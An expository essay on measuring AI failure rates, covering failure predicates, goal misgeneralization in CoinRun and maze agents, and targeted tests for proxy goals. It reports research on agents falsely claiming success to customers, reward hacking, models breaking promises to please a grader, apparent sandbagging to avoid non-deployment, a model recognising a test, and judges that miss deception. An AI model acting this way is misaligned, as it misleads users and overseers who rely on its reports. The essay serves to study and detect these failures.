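Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to allow a useful comparison between simulated and actual rates of common crashes. With 80 airbag crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 63 to 100, so a prediction a third above or below the observed count would fall outside it. For crashes with serious injuries, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so two predictions that differed by a factor of ten could both fall inside it. The mileage also covers many versions of the software, whereas a simulation normally tests one.

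Even if a simulator predicted airbag crashes accurately, that would not show that it predicts deaths accurately. Rear-end collisions account for 34 of the 80 airbag crashes, and the Waymo car was the one hit in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues studied. A simulator could predict these collisions well because it models human drivers well, and still mispredict the driverless car's rare mistakes.

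## Which failures does the definition of failure leave out?

A crash rate counts only crashes, whether it is measured in a simulator or on the road. The Waymo cars that stood still during the San Francisco power cut caused trouble without hitting anything, and a failure predicate based on collisions would have ignored those stops. All the methods described so far share this limit, because they count, weight or search for only the runs that satisfy the predicate.

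### Missed failures and false alarms

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the predicate recognises, and a the share of good runs that it wrongly counts as failures. Then

measured rate = p s + (1 − p) a

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

When failures are rare, false alarms can swamp them. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, the predicate recognises 90% of failures, and it raises one false alarm per 10,000 good runs. The measured rate is

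0.0000009 + 0.0001 = 0.0001009

which is about 100 times too high. If engineers then fixed every real failure, the measured rate would fall by less than 1%. A search has the same trouble, because most of what satisfies this predicate is a false alarm. The blameless collisions that adaptive stress testing kept finding, with a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car, are an example.

A tester who knows s and a can solve the formula for the true rate:

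p = (measured rate − a) / (s − a)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978. They estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the size of that sample. This works well when failures are common. In the example above, however, a tiny error in estimating *a* is as large as *p*. People would have to label about 12 billion good runs to get *p* to within 10% this way, whereas they could estimate *p* directly by labelling 100 million ordinary runs.

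People have much less to check if they review only the runs that the predicate flags. About 110 million runs would produce 11,200 alarms, of which 100 would be real failures. Their review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the predicate missed, because nobody looks at those runs.

Those misses matter most when they are all of one kind. If failures of kind k occur at rate pₖ and the predicate recognises a share sₖ of them, then

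measured rate = Σ pₖ sₖ + (1 − p) a

A kind of failure with sₖ = 0 contributes nothing, however many runs the tester makes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often models with tools cheat on their tasks, reports exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The zeros mean that the benchmark detected no exploits by those two models, but they don't measure how often the models fail in ways it can't detect.

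### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent may be very good at doing the wrong thing, in which case nothing about its runs looks like a failure. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this explicitly in trained agents, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for taking the coin, and the level ends when the character takes it, when the character dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

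Koch and Langosco's team trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, until it reliably reached the coin. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but otherwise it often went past it to the end of the level.

The team later adopted the name *goal misgeneralization* for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, one that coincided with the intended goal in training. In the training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" had required the same behaviour. To find out more precisely what the agent was pursuing, the team built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all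 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent kept going right.

The team also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, agents ignored the coin in fewer runs, and even 2% cut such runs to roughly a third. But the agents also died or got stuck more often. A tester who counted only deaths and stuck runs would therefore have rated the agents with the better goal as less reliable.

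In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident too. The paper does not report how the other 40.87% of levels ended, so the table assumes a split to compare the results of three failure predicates on the same agent.

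| How the level goes | Share of levels (assumed split) | "The agent dies" | "The agent reaches neither the coin nor the end" | "The agent misses the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 59% | Success | Success | Success |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 33% | Success | Success | Failure |
| Gets stuck | 3% | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Dies | 5% | Failure | Failure | Failure |
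| Reported failure rate | | 5% | 8% | 41% |

Suppose more training eliminates every death and every stuck run. Under the first two predicates, the agent would then have no failures, and after three million runs the rule of three would give a failure rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence. But the agent would still run past the coin in about a third of levels or more.

Small differences in the predicate's wording also matter. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it. A predicate that counted running out of time as a failure would include those runs. Together with the deaths, they would bring the failure rate to 41%, even if whoever wrote the predicate had never thought about the coin.

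Even a correct failure predicate can miss a proxy goal if the tests don't include the right conditions. When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that goes right also gets the coin, so "misses the coin" counts only deaths and stuck runs. If the coin were somewhere else in one level in a million, plain Monte Carlo would need millions of runs to show the problem. A search that could move the coin would find the problem almost immediately, so testers who suspect a particular proxy goal can design tests around it.

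### Skilled followers and confident reports

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert that knew the order accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept accumulating penalties. A predicate that checked only whether the agent got lost or lost sight of its partner would not have counted this as a failure.

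In both experiments, the training reward would have made a good failure predicate if someone had measured it in the new conditions. The reward does not work this way for *specification gaming*, where the agent satisfies a flawed rule that its designers wrote. Testers who reuse that rule as the failure predicate will count these runs as successes.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden one that also covers safety. In several puzzles, frontier models scored well on the visible reward but failed on the hidden one, without any training on the task. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, the models scored well on the hidden reward because they had misunderstood the puzzle. Even a failure predicate based on the hidden reward would have passed them, although their good behaviour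 might disappear once they understood the situation.

Customer-service agents can hide failures from anyone who relies on their reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled flight changes, refunds and similar requests. Of these, 1,730 (17.5%) failed a check of the final state, such as whether the database contained the refund. The agent's last message claimed success in 616 of the failures. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over, and the rest were ambiguous. A company that counted only the admitted failures would report a failure rate of 7.6%.

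These results do not establish that the agents were pursuing a wrong goal, since an agent could also have lost track of what it had done. But training could plausibly produce such a goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that training on feedback may reward appearing correct instead of completing the task. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest share of false claims, reasoned at length before answering. Advani found that this reasoning tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

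Checking the database is not enough if it also matters how the agent reached the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that had ended in the correct state on similar tasks, and also required that the agent had not broken procedure, for example by skipping a required check or inventing a policy. The table shows the failure rates on the retail tasks, calculated from the paper's success rates.

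| Model | Final state only | Final state and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 42% |
| Kimi-K2 | 39% | 73% |
| Mistral | 32% | 84% |

The stricter definition of failure doubles GPT-5's failure rate and reverses the order of the other two models. A language model judge identified the violations, so some of the increase could be false alarms. But the team reviewed all 131 successes with violations by hand and confirmed 92% to 95% of the judge's findings.

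### How a danger score can hide these failures

A danger score designed around accidents can lead a search away from a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a CoinRun level where monsters stand near the coin. Their standard agent kept its distance because it needed to get around the monsters to go right. A second agent, retrained to go for the coin, jumped straight to it before the monsters arrived. A danger score based on closeness to the nearest monster would be higher for the second agent, which had the right goal, than for the standard agent, which had the wrong one.

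A search does worse than plain Monte Carlo when failures get lower scores than ordinary runs. Suppose the failure is a calm run past the coin, which happens once in 1,000 runs. At each level, multilevel splitting keeps the tenth of runs scored most dangerous. If a calm run has a 2% chance of being kept, compared with 10% for runs in general, the share of calm runs falls to one in 5,000 after the first selection, then one in 25,000, then one in 125,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the search would produce about one calm run in the first batch and almost none in the next three. Plain Monte Carlo would produce about four in the same total of 4,000 runs.

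Adding "misses the coin" to the predicate would not change this, because the score still rewards closeness to monsters. The tester would also need a score for the new failure, such as the agent's final distance from the coin, and would have to know that the coin matters.

Language-model judges can also rank conversations in the wrong order. Advani asked five models to rate how likely each customer-service conversation was to have failed, using five different prompts. Given one conversation with a false claim of success and one with an admitted failure, the judges rated the false claim as the more likely failure only 18% to 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A search guided by such scores would favour conversations in which the agent admits failure over those in which it misleads the customer.

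### Checking outcomes that people care about

The obvious remedy is a predicate based on what people actually want, such as the coin or the refund, but someone must know the intended outcome in advance and write it as a check that a program can run. This is harder than it seems for software. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of programming tasks. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Roughly half of those that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after allowing for inconsistency among the maintainers. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the agents.

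Automatic tests also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that fixed rules for web tasks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, partly because the rules required an exact answer such as "Acadia National Park". When 44% of good runs are marked as failures, the measured failure rate can't distinguish an agent that fails once in a thousand runs from one that fails once in a million.

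A good outcome predicate counts failures but doesn't explain them. To tell whether an agent learned the wrong goal or lacked skill, the tester also needs some idea of the proxy goal, the one it may have learned instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore scores its agents on suspected proxy goals as well as the true one. In Keys and Chests, a game that rewards agents for opening chests, they may learn to hoard keys instead. The researchers could not easily define this proxy goal, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. The agent could reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that it was collecting too many.

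### Looking at ordinary runs

People can sometimes recognise a failure that they would not have thought to define. Someone who knows that the aim of CoinRun is to collect the coin has a 99.5% chance of seeing the agent miss it at least once in ten ordinary levels where the coin has been moved. The runs people watch should be sampled from the operating distribution, including runs that the predicate passed, because flagged runs contain only the kinds of failure that the tester has already defined.

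Human review can uncover a common blind spot but not measure a rare one. If reviewers recognise a share s of the overlooked failures and find none in N runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such failures is about

3/(sN)

For 1,000 runs, that is 0.3% if the reviewers are perfect and 0.6% if they notice only half of the failures. Reviewers do make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that earlier reviewers had marked as successes and rejected eight. In one false success, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a phone.

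The reviewer must know the intended goal well enough to notice when a run departs from it, and must see enough of the run for the departure to be visible. A reviewer who sees only the agent's final message would mark many of Advani's false successes as successful.

### Letting a model judge

A language model can review far more runs than people can, but its errors may depend on which model is used. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the cases that judges persistently got wrong when grading agents that operate a phone. Judges based on GPT models made 48 errors, 30 of which were rejecting successful runs. Judges based on Qwen models made 78, and 71 of those were accepting failed runs, often because the judge overlooked a condition such as the "nearest" car park or accepted a half-finished task. Switching judges could therefore change an agent's measured failure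 rate even if the agent stayed the same. Using both kinds of judge would still miss some failures, because both wrongly accepted 17 of the same runs.

Giving the judge tools to inspect the results can help. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 mini accepted 37% of failed spreadsheet runs when it could only read the record, and 9% when it had tools. It still rejected a quarter of the successful runs. On file-system tasks, tools lowered the share of failed runs it accepted only from 42% to 38%.

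The judges in Advani's study could barely separate false successes from real ones, even when the prompt included the full specification of the task. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, a simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled conversations caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But the classifier needs labelled examples of the failure, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. About half of its alarms were false. If one conversation in a million were a false success and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 75,000 false alarms for each false success it caught.

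*E-valuator* (2025) presents a method that guarantees a monitor's false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. This controls *a* in the formula but not *s*, so the monitor may still miss a whole kind of failure. For a very reliable agent, the limit would also have to be extremely low, because a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million good runs.

A judge can also learn a proxy goal of its own. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even when every training label is correct, a model may learn to predict the label a human would give instead of the correct one. The two labels match throughout training but can differ on a case that would fool the human. Choosing between them requires examples of runs that looked good but that people know were bad, and testers lack those examples.

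*Process reward models*, which score each step instead of the final result, may not solve this problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run. For example, most of the CoinRun agent's individual jumps were good, so scoring each jump might not have revealed that it was pursuing the wrong objective.

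### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection can miss failures caused by a proxy goal. The tester records normal runs and the program flags departures from them, which seems to avoid the need to define the goal. But an agent with a proxy goal may behave as usual even though the situation has changed. The CoinRun agent, for example, runs right and jumps over obstacles exactly as it did in training.

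*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tried a related idea on CoinRun. The agent could ask a more capable helper to take over when a signal suggested that its situation was unfamiliar. Signals based on the agent's internal state came too late, after it had made its mistake. Further analysis suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case moving the coin would barely change it.

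A detector that monitored the screen could flag a coin in an unusual place, but it would also flag new background colours, unfamiliar enemies and other changes that don't affect the result. Someone who knows that the game is about the coin would still have to decide which alarms to pursue.

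## Can tests be aimed at wrong goals an agent might have learned?

A tester who suspects that the CoinRun agent has learned to go right, rather than to get the coin, can check by moving the coin. The same approach works for other agents if the tester can name the suspected goal and the simulator can create situations where pursuing it leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal.

### Building the test

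The design has five steps:

1. Name a proxy goal that would have earned about as much reward in training as the intended goal.
2. Find the quantity in the simulator that made the two goals coincide, such as the position of the coin.
3. Change that quantity so that the two goals require different actions.
4. Run the agent and record which goal its actions serve.
5. Work out how often an agent that ignored the intended goal would achieve it by accident.

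*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. If a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, an altered level where walls cut it off from the cheese is not distinguishing, because every agent fails there and the run gives no evidence about the agent's goal.

The fifth step matters because agents often step on an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a small maze and found that an agent stepped on a second, invisible object on the way about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one of two objects first in 80% of runs therefore shows as strong a preference as this test can detect.

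### From a targeted result to a failure rate

Suppose the coin is out of its usual place in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary levels. A set of 1,000 ordinary tests has only about a 10% chance of including such a level, whereas every level in a targeted test is one. Write d for the probability that an ordinary run separates the two goals, and h for the probability that the agent then follows the proxy. This failure mode adds d × h to the failure rate. If the agent follows the proxy in 90% of targeted runs, that is

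0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009

or 9 failures per 100,000 runs. The calculation is a simple case of importance sampling, in which the proposal distribution contains only distinguishing levels and every run has an importance weight of d. If the tester knows d, about 11 targeted runs are enough for a 10% error. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.1 million runs.

But the tester has to estimate d separately. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 100 examples, which means checking about a million ordinary levels. This is less work than it sounds, because the tester only has to check where the coin is in each level, without running the agent. If the tester can only guess that d lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 90 per 100,000, and more targeted runs won't narrow that range.

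The targeted levels also have to resemble the distinguishing levels that occur in use. Suppose 90% of misplaced coins lie on the agent's route, where it misses 10% of them, and the other 10% lie on a high platform, where it misses 95%. Then h is 18.5%. A test with equal numbers of both would give 52.5%, almost three times too high.

The same arithmetic also gives an upper limit on failures when targeted tests find none. If the agent never follows the proxy in 100 targeted runs, the rule of three puts h below 3%. With d at 1 in 10,000, this proxy goal adds fewer than 3 failures per million runs. Ordinary testing would need a million runs without a failure to establish the same limit. The limit applies only to this proxy goal and to the kinds of level in the test.

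### Cheese, keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) applied this design to several games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the original CoinRun paper. In one game, they trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved as it grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this guide was often slightly wrong during training. CoinRun agents needed less variety. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels removed most of the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of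 the level could find coins in any position.

In the keys-and-chests game, each chest the agent opens uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

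An agent that hoards keys may still open every chest, but later. A test that checks only whether the chests are open at the end could miss the hoarding, so the tester also has to record the order of events or the time taken.

### Which wrong goal is it?

When an agent fails a targeted test, its behaviour follows something that coincides with the suspected proxy in those levels, but several goals may fit that behaviour. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" and "go to the end wall" predicted the same behaviour until the team let the agent pass through the wall.

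A second maze experiment shows that the first explanation of an agent's behaviour can be far from the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which suggested that it had learned the target's colour rather than its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this using more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and their first agent still chose the gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels). Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

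Their explanation is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies mainly on red barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on green detects both objects and may choose the line. The apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel, which retraining with a new seed can change.

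Some agents did not fit this explanation either. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. The result of a targeted test therefore applies only to the agent tested, and a developer who retrains the agent should repeat the test.

Testing many goals against each other avoids betting on one suspicion. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Most of the agents had two such targets, one after the other. The researchers then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs, with 100 mazes per pair. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

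P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this, so a tester could skip many of the comparisons. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these tests, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested. After training on a second target, agents also kept some preference for features of the first.

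### Language models that please the grader

Many language models learn from a *grader*, an automatic process that scores their answers during training. One suspected proxy goal is to do whatever the grader rewards. This leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, and there is no object like the coin that testers can move to separate the two goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's beliefs instead.

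Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then got a programming task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but they could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The experiment used models from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

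| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The documents have to say that the grader and someone else want different things, because a model may otherwise infer that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, so it adopted the style. A test that changed only one party's wishes would have led the team to the wrong conclusion about whom the model was trying to please.

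The team also checked the method on models with known goals. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership, and tested them with neutral choices of coding style. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the team thinks the extra training was too weak to reverse this.

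We cannot turn these percentages into a failure rate. The documents themselves changed how often the models broke promises, so the difference between the two copies is more meaningful than either percentage alone. A failure rate also depends on d, which nobody knows. Here d is how often a model in use meets a task where it believes the grader and the developer want different things. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

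A simpler test would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it.

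Bad behavior can also have more than one explanation. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, re-examined a test in which a model reads that it will not be deployed, and will lose some of what it has learned, if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. With two rewritten versions of the instructions, that share of runs fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

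Gerson and Aditya conclude that the low scores came entirely from confusion about what the user wanted. Their evidence is a little weaker than they suggest, because both rewrites also made the threat less prominent. One labelled it as a note for developers that models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes. A cleaner comparison would clarify the user's wishes and leave the threat as it was. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sets out a more systematic design, which presents the same conflict between a goal and a harmful action in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated mailbox, to separate the model's choice from how the conflict is presented.

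### Training on the levels that expose the problem

A developer who finds a wrong goal can add levels to the agent's training that distinguish it from the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues retrained their second CoinRun agent this way, without giving it any information about rewards on the levels with moved coins. The minimax regret study examined how many such levels an agent needs by varying their share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, using ordinary training on randomly drawn levels.

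| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

These thresholds depend on details of the game. In the second game, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once. When the team marked each position once, the agents were much less likely to learn the wrong goal.

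Ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place because the rare levels that distinguish it from the intended goal hardly affect the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, always pursuing the proxy lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent that always pursues the proxy.

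The study's alternative is to train on the levels with the highest *regret*:

regret = best reward possible on the level − reward the agent gets

When the mouse runs to an empty corner and misses the cheese, its regret is high. Regret is thus a danger score that rises when a skilled agent pursues the wrong goal, even if nobody has specified that goal in advance. The training program keeps 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and returns to them often. A more advanced version also creates similar levels by making small random changes to these.

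The best version kept the agent from learning the wrong goal in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing. But it used the exact highest reward possible on each level, which the team could calculate only because the mazes were simple. A more practical version used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on the level. In keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the program underestimated how much the agent could improve on them.

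The subtraction in the formula is essential. When the team searched for levels with low reward instead of high regret, usually about 80% of the levels collected were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. Adaptive stress testing has a similar problem when it finds collisions that no car could avoid.

Better training did not always remove the wrong goal everywhere. When the team tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze, some agents that did well overall still failed at certain positions. A developer who has trained an agent on distinguishing levels should therefore test it on new kinds of variation.

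More varied training may not help at all against the goal of pleasing the grader. The grader also sets the reward in the new tasks, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will score well on all of them.

### Goals that nobody suspects

A targeted test takes few resources and, unlike a crash count, helps the developer see what to fix. The main objection is that somebody has to suspect the wrong goal before testing for it. The designer chooses what to vary based on guesses about the goal, so a series of clean results may show only that those guesses were wrong.

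Looking inside an agent can suggest new guesses about which goals it learned. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers studied a simulated mouse trained with cheese near the top right corner of its mazes. They found parts of its network that tracked the cheese, and replaced their activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This could steer the mouse towards places with no cheese, but it worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. When the activity came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still headed for the top right. Both the cheese and the corner seem to have influenced the mouse, which suggests a test that gradually moves the cheese away from that route.

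Internal evidence can also mislead testers about an agent's goal, so hypotheses based on it still need to be checked against behaviour. Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the CoinRun agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. Someone who relied on those estimates would have expected the agent to stop at a wall it could pass through, but the agent ran through it.

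An agent's training history can also suggest which wrong goals to test for. Brown and Young describe an agent by a few hidden variables, simulate how each stage of training would change them, and use the result to predict which objects the agent will pursue in new mazes. They report good accuracy, including for types of training history they had not used to fit the method. Modern language models are also trained in several stages, so goals rewarded in an early stage are worth testing for, though the evidence that such goals persist comes from small mazes.

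Searching for levels where an agent has high regret doesn't require guessing what wrong goal it learned. The minimax regret study proves that if an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels the simulator can produce. However, the search works only if the reward is right even in strange levels and the simulator can produce the levels that matter. If the simulator could not move the coin, the search would find nothing wrong with the CoinRun agent's goal.
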